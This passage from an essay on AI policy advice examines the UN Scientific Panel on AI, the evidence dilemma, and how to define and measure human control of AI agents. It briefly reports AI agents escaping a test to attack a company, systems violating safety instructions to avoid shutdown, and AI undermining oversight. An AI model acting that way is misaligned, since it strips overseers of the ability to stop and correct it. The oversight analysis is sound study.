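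In a later book, which Betz quotes, Douglas objects that scientists who state their uncertainty must still decide that the statement is accurate enough, and that this decision always involves a moral judgement about the consequences of error. Betz replies that Douglas would have to show this for every hedged claim, however weak. Some claims, such as that the Earth is not a disc, are so secure that the remaining doubt has no practical importance, and nobody asks for a moral judgement before accepting them.

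Betz seems to be right that a careful panel can nearly always find something to write that is beyond reasonable doubt, but the result may not help anyone decide. "It is possible that people will lose control of advanced AI" is a very secure claim, but, like the word "may" in the Panel's warning of catastrophe, it doesn't indicate how likely the outcome is. Assessors also have to choose which possibilities to mention, because no report could list them all. A report that mentions extinction and omits a cure for cancer, or the reverse, may contain only true sentences and still push its readers in one direction. Betz accepts that value-free advice might sometimes be harmful, for example if officials ignore it as too nuanced, and thinks this needs more study.

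Press releases can also leave out a report's hedges. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote in a report that evaluation methods and governance frameworks "are not keeping pace" with AI. The United Nations wrote in its press release for the report that safeguards "cannot keep pace". Changing "are not" to "cannot" turns a description of the present into a suggestion that nobody can fix the problem.

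Assessors could combine Betz's conditionals with the threshold formula. They might write that a government should treat a hazard as real at a probability of 20% if it thinks missing the hazard would be more than four times as bad as a false alarm. This sentence contains no recommendation, and a minister can see exactly which value judgement remains. For hazards without a usable probability, assessors could at least state how probable the hazard would have to be before a given precaution was worth taking.

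### Where scholars draw the line

Philosophers who write about inductive risk ask whether values affect scientific findings. Other scholars have asked which questions scientists should answer and who decides this.

Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, wanted to separate questions that science could answer from those it couldn't. His 1972 essay *Science and Trans-Science* describes questions that look scientific but that no feasible experiment could answer. His best-known example is whether a very small dose of radiation raises the mutation rate in mice by half a percent. Researchers would need about eight billion mice to find out. Weinberg thought that scientists should make clear where their knowledge ends, and that the public had a right to take part in debates about questions beyond that point.

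The probability of severe loss of control fits his description well, since nobody can run an experiment to measure it. But the range of questions science can answer changes over time. In 2023, people could only speculate about whether a large group of AI agents would break out of a test and attack another company. By the summer of 2026, investigators had transcripts of agents doing it. Somebody also has to judge whether science can answer a given question, and experts and officials may disagree.

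In a 1983 article, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn called the effort to separate science from other activities "boundary-work" and showed that scientists did it differently depending on whom they were competing with. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall stressed that science was useful when he compared it with religion, but that it was pure and theoretical when he compared it with engineering. The legal scholar Sheila Jasanoff found something similar among American regulators in the 1980s. Experts got to answer the questions that officials called scientific, and political appointees answered the ones they called policy, so companies, agencies and campaigners fought over the label.

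The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does boundary-work when it describes its mandate as "scientific, not political". The United States did the same when it called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Governments negotiated part of the boundary in the General Assembly by limiting the Panel to non-military AI, although whether a model can hack a power station is a scientific question even if an army is using the model.

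Critics of Gieryn and Jasanoff worry that if the line is only a product of negotiation, nobody can object when a government moves it to suppress an awkward result. This doesn't follow, because people can negotiate who answers a question without negotiating what the measurements were. Still, describing how people draw the line gives a panel little help in deciding what to write.

Roger Pielke, an American political scientist, describes four roles for experts in his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*. A "pure scientist" publishes research without regard to its use, and a "science arbiter" answers factual questions from officials. An "issue advocate" argues for one course of action and so narrows the choice. An "honest broker of policy alternatives" widens the choice, or at least clarifies it. Pielke accepts open advocacy but objects to experts who present their own preference as something that science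 requires. Saying that the evidence "demands action" comes close to this.

Pielke also explains why such wording can seem harmless. When a tornado approaches a town, everyone wants to survive, so a good forecast nearly settles what to do. On abortion, people's values differ, and no amount of data will settle the question. Some of the Panel's subjects, such as AI-generated images of child abuse, resemble the tornado. Others, such as how far to slow innovation for safety, do not. The Panel can be blunter about the first kind because its readers already share the aim.

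An honest broker still has to decide which options to include. Ottmar Edenhofer, an economist who co-chaired the IPCC's working group on cutting emissions, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch tried to address this problem in a 2015 article, *Cartography of Pathways*. They reject the arrangement in which politicians set the aims and scientists supply the means, because people often change their minds about an aim once they learn how expensive or harmful it would be to pursue. They want assessors to map several policy pathways, each combining an aim with the measures to reach it and their likely side effects. The pathways should represent the main political views in dispute, and assessors should revise the map as people learn from it.

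The Panel's comparison of open and closed AI models is a partial map of this kind. Proprietary models give outsiders no control and give developers the most power to prevent misuse, though the Panel considers even that power insufficient. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, give outsiders some control but leave developers with almost no power to prevent misuse. A government that mainly wants independence from foreign companies might favor open-weight models based on this comparison, while one that mainly fears cyberattacks might favor proprietary models. A full map would also cover the cost of each pathway and who would bear it.

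Of these approaches, mapping pathways seems the most useful for a body that cannot make recommendations, because it lets experts discuss policies in detail without choosing one. It is also the most demanding, because assessors need to know what effects policies have, and for AI they mostly don't yet. For now, the Panel could map only a few choices that have decent evidence and state clearly which aims it has left out.

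### The country groups that governments removed in 2014

A dispute about this line arose at the IPCC in April 2014, when governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of the report on cutting emissions. The draft contained figures that sorted countries by World Bank income group and showed that much of the recent growth in emissions had come from upper-middle-income countries, a group that included China. Some delegations objected, and the governments took the figures out of the summary, though they stayed in the longer report.

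Several developing countries objected to the figures, though nobody had shown that they were wrong. The UN climate convention of 1992 divides countries into developed countries, which have the heavier obligations, and the rest. Governments were negotiating a new agreement, due in Paris in 2015, and the objecting countries feared that income groups in an official IPCC summary would become the basis for new obligations.

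Some of the scientists who wrote the report were dismayed by this. By Weinberg's standard they had a good case for objecting, because science can answer how much each country emits. But science cannot determine how to group the countries in a short summary. Grouping them by income draws attention to who can afford to cut emissions. Grouping them by total emissions since the industrial revolution draws attention to who caused most of the warming, and makes rich countries look worse. Emissions per person would give another picture. Several of the scientists argued in the journal *Science* that summer that no way of presenting such data is politically neutral.

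The delegates were therefore right that the figures had political implications, but deleting them was a poor remedy. Ministers who read only the summary lost accurate information, and nothing replaced it. An honest broker in Pielke's sense would have printed two or three groupings side by side and, following Edenhofer and Kowarsch's approach, added a line under each explaining which idea of fairness it supports. This would have taken more space, and some governments might have blocked it anyway, since they were defending a negotiating position and were unlikely to want the alternatives included.

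AI assessors face the same choice when they describe who builds AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, those in China produced 35, and those in the rest of the world produced 13. Grouped by country, the figures make AI development look like a race in which most countries have fallen behind. The Panel also reports that private companies produced 91% of the notable models, and that single firms hold at least 80% of the world market at several steps in the supply chain. These figures make AI development look like a problem for competition authorities. The Panel avoided the mistake in the Berlin draft by giving both sets of figures.

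Governments have no such power over the Panel's reports, but they also cannot point out one-sided choices before publication, so these complaints come afterwards.

### The dispute over the Panel's definition of AI

Two weeks after the Preliminary Report, Salvaggio (2026) objected in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the Panel's definition of AI systems leaves out the people who make them. The Panel had defined AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". It said they turn inputs into outputs with varying degrees of autonomy, and that modern ones "learn from experience represented by data".

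He compares the Panel's definition of AI with three earlier ones. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives" and is "designed to operate" with some autonomy. In 2023 the OECD dropped both phrases and referred to "explicit or implicit objectives" instead. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 kept the new wording on objectives but restored "designed to operate". The Panel's definition mentions neither design nor objectives.

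Salvaggio thinks this matters because governments treat the UN's assessment as a reference point. If they adopt a definition in which machines act by themselves, their policies may overlook the companies that built and directed the machines. He also sees the influence of Bengio, who worries about systems that behave in ways their designers did not anticipate. Salvaggio thinks such warnings are free advertising for the industry because they make its products sound very powerful.

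Salvaggio's charge of erasure goes too far. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI points out that private firms make many of the key decisions about AI, and that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable". It also names design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm, in a passage on human rights that Salvaggio quotes with approval. He replies that the definition undermines such passages, but the companies are easy to find after page 11. The Panel also mentions people just after the words he quotes, where it explains that models learn from "human cultural traces" such as texts and images. This is a weaker answer to his charge, because it presents people as a source of data rather than as makers.

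A warning can serve as advertising for a company and still be true. Salvaggio's account of Bengio's influence is an inference from the text, and the Panel has published no drafting record that could confirm or refute it.

The OECD had a reason to drop "human-defined objectives". A model can pick up an objective from its training data without anyone having stated it, a danger that the Panel's brief on AI agents addresses. If a law covered only systems with human-defined objectives, the developer of an agent whose goals nobody chose could argue that the law did not apply. The wording whose removal Salvaggio regrets would therefore have weakened accountability.

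His complaint about "designed" is stronger. The EU's wording shows that a definition can mention designers and still cover systems with unintended goals. The Panel could write that AI systems are machine systems that people design, train and deploy, and keep the rest of its definition, without losing accuracy. His fear that governments will copy the definition is also reasonable, since EU lawmakers took most of theirs from the OECD.

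Weinberg's test doesn't settle this dispute, because a definition is a choice of words and no experiment could refute it. Jasanoff's and Gieryn's work better explains why people argue about it. If a definition places the trouble in what machines do, governments will turn to computer scientists, and if it places the trouble in what companies do, they will turn to lawyers and regulators. Tucker and colleagues made a similar complaint about the brief on AI agents. A panel can reduce the problem by stating what a definition is for. A definition meant to help researchers compare capabilities need not mention companies, but one that might end up in a liability law should.

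Salvaggio also notes that the Panel tends to draw its examples of harm from language models and its examples of benefit from other kinds of AI. In the executive summary, for instance, the Panel lists advances in conversation, programming and reasoning, then writes that "these gains" have led to useful applications such as AlphaFold. But AlphaFold is a specialised system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and progress in chatbots contributed little to it. Later in the report, the Panel carefully distinguishes task-specific from general-purpose AI and explains that task-specific AI is easier to govern in high-stakes fields. However, many officials had only the summary in their own language, and a minister deciding whether to restrict chatbots should not count AlphaFold among their benefits.

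## Deciding before the evidence is complete

A minister who has the full report in a language they read may still lack the facts that would settle a decision, because nobody has them yet. Waiting for those facts is also a decision, and AI may change a lot in the meantime.

### The evidence dilemma

AI systems gain capabilities quickly, while researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about the effects. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this problem the evidence dilemma. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI puts more emphasis on timing, warning that the evidence may arrive too late to use.

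Uncertainty about AI is harder to deal with than ordinary uncertainty, because the systems may change before a study is finished and some steps are permanent. For example, once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), nobody can recall them. By contrast, a government that is unsure whether a town needs a bridge can commission a traffic survey and lose only a few months.

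Findings can become outdated within months. In February 2026, using evidence published before December, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape everyone's control. The Hugging Face break-in followed in July. The AI agents involved did not escape permanently, so the February finding may still have been correct, but a government that planned to rely on it for a year would not have been cautious enough.

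The evidence dilemma also differs from the precautionary principle, a rule that regulators must not postpone action solely because the science is uncertain. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) gives three conditions for applying the principle: the harm is uncertain, it would be serious or irreversible, and inaction is riskier than proportionate prevention. People who disagree about AI policy mostly disagree about the third condition, so the principle cannot settle their argument. In the debate about whether AI systems can suffer, *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) points out that the principle also faces the problem of uncertain probabilities.

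### A worked example

Suppose a new kind of AI system might cause a severe harm. Restricting the system now costs C = 10 and prevents the harm. If nobody restricts it, the harm occurs with probability p = 0.1 and costs H = 500. These figures are invented, and the unit could be billions of dollars.

Governments could instead wait and restrict the system only if evidence shows that the harm is coming. With probability q, the harm becomes irreversible before they have usable evidence. Otherwise they restrict the system in time and pay C then. The expected cost of waiting is:

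p × [q × H + (1 − q) × C]

Waiting is better when this is less than C. If q is 0.1, it is 0.1 × (50 + 9) = 5.9, so governments should wait. If q is 0.3, it is 0.1 × (150 + 7) = 15.7, so they should restrict the system now. The break-even value of q is about 0.18. Two governments could therefore agree on how likely and how bad the harm is but disagree about whether to act now, because one expects the evidence to come sooner.

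A third option is for governments to spend 1 on testing and reporting. If this cuts q from 0.3 to 0.1, the total is 1 + 5.9 = 6.9, less than the total for restricting now or simply waiting. If q stays at 0.3, the total is 16.7, the highest so far. Testing beats an immediate restriction only if it brings q below about 0.16.

The best choice also depends on the probability of harm. The table assumes that q is 0.3 without testing and 0.1 with it.

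| Probability of harm | Restrict now | Wait | Test, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 5% | 10 | 7.9 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 10 | 15.7 | 6.9 |
| 20% | 10 | 31.4 | 12.8 |

With these figures, testing is the cheapest option whenever the probability is between about 1% and 15%, so people who disagree widely about the danger could still agree on testing.

Scientists can try to estimate p and physical and economic effects, such as how many people would fall ill or how much a restriction would slow drug research, but they cannot determine how to combine deaths, lost research and money into a single H or C, or how to weigh one country's losses against another's. Choosing to minimise the average loss is also a value judgement, since some people would accept a loss of more than 10 to rule out a loss of 500.

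The value of q depends on how soon researchers can detect the danger, how fast legislatures move and how much proof officials demand, so it is partly scientific and partly political. Because of inductive risk, setting the standard of proof also involves a value judgement. A government that demands more proof is more likely to get it too late.

The example leaves out a good deal. Restrictions may fail, and they may cost more later, once businesses depend on the system, or less, if better evidence allows a narrower rule.

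### The value of waiting

If there were no danger of being too late, the expected cost of waiting in the example would be only 1, because governments would pay the 10 only in the one case in ten where the harm was coming. Learning before committing would save them 9. Economists call this saving quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Arrow and Fisher introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry also introduced it that year. Each rise of 0.1 in q adds 4.9 to the expected cost of waiting, so the saving falls to zero when q reaches about 0.18.

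Arrow and Fisher considered land that people could not restore after developing it. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) explain in *Quasi-Option Value* that a planner who ignores the chance of learning more will underrate the case for leaving the land alone. The benefits of development may still be large enough to justify going ahead at once.

The argument for waiting for more evidence favours delaying whichever step is harder to reverse, so both sides of the AI debate can use it. Opponents of regulation can say that governments should learn more before they commit to a law, and the OECD notes that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too. Supporters of regulation can make the same case for delaying the release of a model. Releasing model weights seems harder to reverse than passing a law, because a legislature can repeal a bad law, though it may be slow to do so.

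Delay is useful only if it produces information. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish cases where people can learn without going ahead from cases where they cannot. Biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants while the forest is still standing, but an oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil. AI involves both kinds of learning. A developer can test before release whether a model finds software flaws, but nobody can observe how millions of people come to depend on a chatbot until they use it. The need to learn from use strengthens the case for some release, though perhaps only on a small scale.

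In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine the two kinds of learning in one model. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a company may scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator revises as information comes in. They prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know what the company has learned or exactly what it wants. The company in their model gains more than society from success, or suffers less from failure, and it knows at least as much as the regulator. So if it chooses to go slower than the cap, its reason is probably good for society as well.

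To set the cap, however, the regulator must start with a probability that the technology is dangerous (p) and a view of how bad the harm would be (H). The speed limit deals with the company's private knowledge, but governments still have to argue about p and H.

### The case for waiting until harm is demonstrated

A restriction is certain to burden people who have done nothing wrong, so they can reasonably ask for evidence. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, appealed to "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to keep existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of earlier computer systems.

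Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue for this position in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, beginning with legitimacy. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so a government that restricts AI because of a probability must be able to explain where the probability came from.

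Insurers estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but no past event is similar enough to human extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate the risk from large asteroids using physics and the record of smaller impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and its governance. Estimates of the risk from AI therefore rest on personal judgement, and forecasters differ enormously. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterwards, the median AI expert still put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median expert forecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave at least 12%, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less.

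Narayanan and Kapoor show why governments cannot use forecasters' records to decide whom to trust about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate the probability of every remote danger without anyone noticing.

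*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities because they let people track who predicts AI progress accurately. This is a good reason to forecast test scores or job losses, which Narayanan and Kapoor agree can be useful, but it does not address their point about extinction.

They are less convincing when they add that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk reliably, it is hard to see how they can know whether a restriction would raise or lower it. Poor data can also make a danger look too small. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, points out that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low probability of extinction, but that estimate would reflect today's technology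 rather than the future systems that people worry about.

Waiting for more evidence works best when harms are frequent, limited and reversible. If a chatbot gives poor tax advice, a regulator can count the complaints and order a correction. In the example's terms, H is small and q is low. Most of the debate is about severe risks, for which neither is true.

### The case for acting early on severe risks

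Supporters of early action, such as the Center for AI Policy in *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024), argue that a disaster can be foreseeable even if it has never happened before. A good safety record can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and this record helped lead engineers to neglect warnings about the tenth. Researchers predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone had detected it, and their prediction prompted people to look for it.

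Some experts think the danger from AI is close. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who estimated the probability of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 from each of 24 risks. The experts gave every risk a probability of at least 5%, even if governments and companies took pragmatic measures. They expected these measures to cut the probability of catastrophe from misaligned AI by eight percentage points, to 9%, and from dangerous capabilities by ten points, to 12%.

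Narayanan and Kapoor would give little weight to these figures because they distrust surveys that merely add up researchers' guesses. Some caution is reasonable, since some of the experts may have used "catastrophic" loosely. They gave environmental harm a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe within about four years, the same as weapons and cyberattacks. The estimated reductions are more useful to a government than the totals because they indicate what it would gain by acting.

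Early action does not require a precise probability if the harm is bad enough. With q at 0.3 in the worked example, restricting the system beats waiting whenever p is above about 6%, so the decision is the same whether p is 10% or 30%. But if H were 500,000 instead of 500, the same calculation would favour a restriction at a probability of only 1 in 15,000, and almost any frightening story might justify one. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is enough reason to believe in God.

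The case for acting early is therefore strongest when a specific restriction would sacrifice little, there is a plausible route to severe harm, and a timely warning is unlikely. The case is weak for a general halt to AI development justified by the size of H alone, because a halt would also delay benefits to health and science, which count towards C.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, think both sides pay too little attention to where evidence comes from. Governments that wait passively will get a biased sample of the evidence, because companies do not publish everything they learn. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what is easy to measure. It is easier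 to test whether a chatbot insults an ethnic group than to detect subtler prejudices in how it describes people.

Industries facing regulation have exploited demands for more evidence. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues set his words beside recent objections to AI regulation and invite readers to guess which is which. The resemblance is striking, but it does not show that the recent objections are wrong, since people have also asked for more evidence when a risk really was doubtful, though those cases are less famous.

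Their main proposal distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. For example, banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels on food is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because process rules produce the missing evidence and usually cost much less.

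One paper lists 15 goals for process regulation. The goals include setting up AI institutes and requiring developers to register frontier models, commission outside risk assessments, document how they would shut a system down, and report serious incidents. By February 2025, the European Union had met nine of the goals fully and five partly. Canada and the United Kingdom had each met only one, by creating an institute.

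Requiring developers to document risks would inform officials, and Casper and colleagues expect it would also push developers towards better practice. Without a legal duty, a company has a reason not to write down a danger, because a court may later use the document against it. Lawyers sometimes advise engineers to be careful about what they write down. If every developer had to record its risks and courts could compare the records, a company that had ignored a known danger would look worse than its competitors.

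Critics might call these rules burdensome, or a first step towards heavier ones. Casper and colleagues reply that large developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that evidence-based policy is working as it should if later evidence persuades a legislature to go further. Both replies are reasonable, although the first applies less well to small companies.

A more serious problem is that a rule can lead developers to produce paperwork that contains no evidence. Jackson and colleagues report that the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the promises made in Seoul all call for developers to assess large-scale risks but leave the methods largely undefined. The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" methods, but experts disagree on what those are. In the worked example, a developer that files a long but uninformative assessment has spent the 1 and left q at 0.3.

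The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It describes three responses: tests that change as models improve, methods for examining what happens inside a model, and continuous measurement after release. All three would lower q if they work. But outsiders can examine the inside of a closed model only if its developer gives them deeper access, and developers have no common standard for sharing data on how people use their systems. Voluntary research alone will probably not fix either problem, which supports the case for legal duties.

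### How far apart the two camps are

Casper and colleagues wrote partly in response to *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Bommasani and 16 others. Bommasani's group argued that governments should adopt "highly committal" policies only when the evidence for the underlying risks meets a high standard. Casper and colleagues found the article's research milestones too vague and objected that five of the 17 authors had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect.

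The two groups disagree less than this suggests. The 2024 article already supported a registry, tests and incident reporting, though without giving regulators a particular role. By 2025 Bommasani and a larger group were recommending that governments protect outside researchers from legal action and require big developers to disclose more about their safety practices. Someone can demand strong evidence for costly restrictions and still accept weaker evidence for rules that produce information.

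Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor were in the writing group for the 2026 Safety Report, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. Because the report is non-prescriptive, it could describe the evidence dilemma without these experts having to agree on how to resolve it.

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) takes a middle position, recommending that institutions act on the best available evidence, state what is uncertain, monitor the results and revise their controls. Few people would object to this, partly because it does not specify which evidence should lead to which control.

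If-then commitments are more definite. A government or company states in advance what it will do if a certain finding appears. For example, a developer might commit not to release a model that can carry out a complete cyberattack without help until specific safeguards are in place. People who disagree about whether a model will ever do this can still agree on the response. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, argues that anyone who sincerely wants evidence-based regulation should be willing to name such triggers. Agreeing on them early would also lower q, because governments would not have to start negotiating after the evidence appeared.

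The Panel notes that developers still define their own risk thresholds, and a company under commercial pressure could set one too high or decide that a model has not quite reached it. Governments could set the triggers instead, but they would need to know whether anyone can measure the triggers. Scientific assessors could tell them, and could estimate how much warning each trigger would give, without recommending where to set it.

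## What human control of AI means and how to measure it

Governments have begun to ask for human control of AI but have not agreed on how to tell whether they have it. According to UN News' *Science-led governance of AI can help power sustainable development*, Guterres said at an event alongside the New Delhi summit in February 2026 that human control must be "a technical reality – not a slogan". He asked for "meaningful human oversight in every high-stakes decision" and named justice, healthcare and credit. He also wanted people to be able to understand a decision, challenge it and get an answer.

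In November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He hopes the G20 group of large economies will agree to it in 2027, while Britain holds the presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI serves good ends. Burnham was most worried about AI that improves itself without human direction.

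Guterres was thinking mainly of decisions about individuals, and Burnham of systems that act by themselves. A standard that suits one will probably fit the other badly, because a bank can reverse a wrong loan refusal a week later, while an agent may do its damage in seconds, before anyone has a decision to appeal.

The Compact has no text yet. The UK AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Britain will seek agreement on the Compact before introducing its own AI law, although some in Parliament want stronger oversight at home. Britain may therefore first have to define control precisely in the institute's standards.

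### Control, oversight and alignment

Human control is people's ability to reliably direct, constrain and stop an AI system. Human oversight is the set of arrangements through which they exercise that control: who watches the system, what they can see, what they may do and how much time they have. An organisation can have these arrangements and still be unable to control the system reliably.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. It is a property of the system, whether or not anyone is monitoring it. Burnham's first guardrail combines alignment, oversight and control. AI that "does what we want" is aligned, people need oversight to tell when it is going wrong, and they need control to step in.

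No developer can currently guarantee alignment. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter to Burnham in which the leaders of the AI Security Institute wrote that there were "no known methods" for making sure a model always behaves as its developers want. The institute also told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026). Nobody would know how to comply with a compact that required alignment, but developers can at least make measurable progress on detecting problems and intervening.

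Before Guterres used the word "meaningful", campaigners against autonomous weapons had begun to demand "meaningful human control" around 2013, mostly without defining it. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a definition with two conditions in their 2018 article *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and recognise their own responsibility for its effects.

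Neither condition requires a person to approve every action. A self-driving car could meet both while its passengers sleep, but a soldier who presses a button whenever a screen turns red could fail the second. Three simple cases show how much the terms can differ in meaning.

| Case | Oversight | Control | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer approves everything | On paper only | The reviewer could refuse but never does | Unknown |
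| Nobody can stop an obedient system | Possibly good | People can give it orders but cannot halt it | Good so far |
| Nobody supervises a well-behaved system | None | Somebody could perhaps stop it but would not know when to | Apparently good |

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported a real case like the reviewer's, in which doctors at the American health insurer Cigna rejected more than 300,000 payment claims over two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If it is right, a doctor made every rejection, but none of those doctors could have met the tracing condition, because nobody can understand a case in a second.

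An obedient system might be an agent that pays a company's suppliers exactly as instructed but reads new instructions only after finishing a batch. If a clerk enters the wrong exchange rate, the agent's obedience makes the error worse because it will pay the whole batch at that rate. The agent also fails the tracking condition because it cannot respond to the clerk's good reason for stopping the payments.

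A well-behaved system that nobody monitors may never do any harm, but its owners have only the absence of complaints to reassure them. If its behaviour changed, they would learn of it from the damage. The 2025 Safety Report called this "passive" loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight, and contrasted it with "active" loss of control, in which an AI system undermines that oversight. A reviewer who approves everything is another example of passive loss of control.

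### Five quantities

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finds in its Preliminary Report that human oversight is not yet a measurable requirement. A law can require a person to oversee a system, but inspectors have no agreed figure to check.

Oversight is easier to measure in parts, and an accident with ordinary software shows what those parts are. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes when old code began sending unwanted orders to the stock market. The code had no misaligned goals, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American markets, found failures at nearly every point where people might have kept control.

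Authorisation failed first. A technician had missed one of the firm's eight servers when installing new code, and the firm did not require anyone to check the work. For an AI agent, an inspector could list the actions that require a person's approval and count how many the agent carried out without it.

Knight's staff also failed to act on 97 emails that an internal system sent them before the market opened. The emails mentioned an error, but the firm had not set them up as alarms. Detection can be measured as the share of harmful actions that trigger an alarm, but this figure is of little use without the number of false alarms. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The monitor raises 95 true alarms and 1,998 false ones. More than 95% of the alarms are then false, and a reviewer who notices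 this may well start dismissing them unread.

The next quantity is the time from an alarm until the system stops. If an agent acts once a second and stopping it takes ten minutes, it takes 600 further actions. A hundred copies of the agent would take 60,000. Actions before the alarm also count, so if the monitor takes five minutes to detect the problem, a single agent will have taken 900 actions by the time it stops.

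Reviewers can get faster, but probably not fast enough to matter at this speed. Slowing the agent works better. At one action a minute, it takes 10 actions during the same ten-minute delay instead of 600. But companies buy agents largely for their speed, so they will be reluctant to slow them down unless their competitors have to do the same.

The procedure for stopping a system also has to work when someone uses it. Knight Capital's engineers tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was correct, which spread the problem to all eight. Drills would help, but even after 100 successful drills in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. Drills also provide evidence only about the conditions they test. AI agents may make stopping harder by resisting it. The Panel reports laboratory cases in which AI systems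 violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

Once a system has stopped, people still need to reverse what it did. The exchange cancelled the trades in only a handful of the affected stocks, and Knight had to bear the rest of the loss. If 2% of an agent's actions are irreversible, such as sending a payment or publishing a file, then the 600 actions in the example include 12 that nobody can undo. Requiring approval in advance for that 2% would reduce that number to zero, as long as the agent could not get around the requirement. People could then use backups to undo the other 588.

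The quantities are therefore partial substitutes. A company with slow reviewers can compensate by limiting what its agents may do without permission, and a company whose agents cannot take irreversible actions can tolerate taking longer to stop them. A standard that set a requirement for only one quantity, such as the presence of a human reviewer, would not account for these trade-offs.

A companion report in *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) takes a similar approach, with ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. Human oversight is the tenth, and there are separate principles for interruptibility, auditability, traceable identity and least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. An agent like the payment agent above could satisfy the oversight principle but fail the one on interruptibility.

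Scientific assessors could report that a given arrangement lets through 600 actions, 12 of them irreversible. Governments should decide whether 12 is too many, because the answer depends on what the actions are, whom they harm and how useful the agent is. The Manchester Compact could set a limit such as "no irreversible action without approval, and no more than 60 actions after an alarm". Governments would also need a way to check the figures without relying on the developer.

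### Article 14 and the people who do the reviewing

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, so it is closer to Guterres's concerns than to Burnham's. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected behaviour, interpret its output correctly, override or reverse that output, and bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

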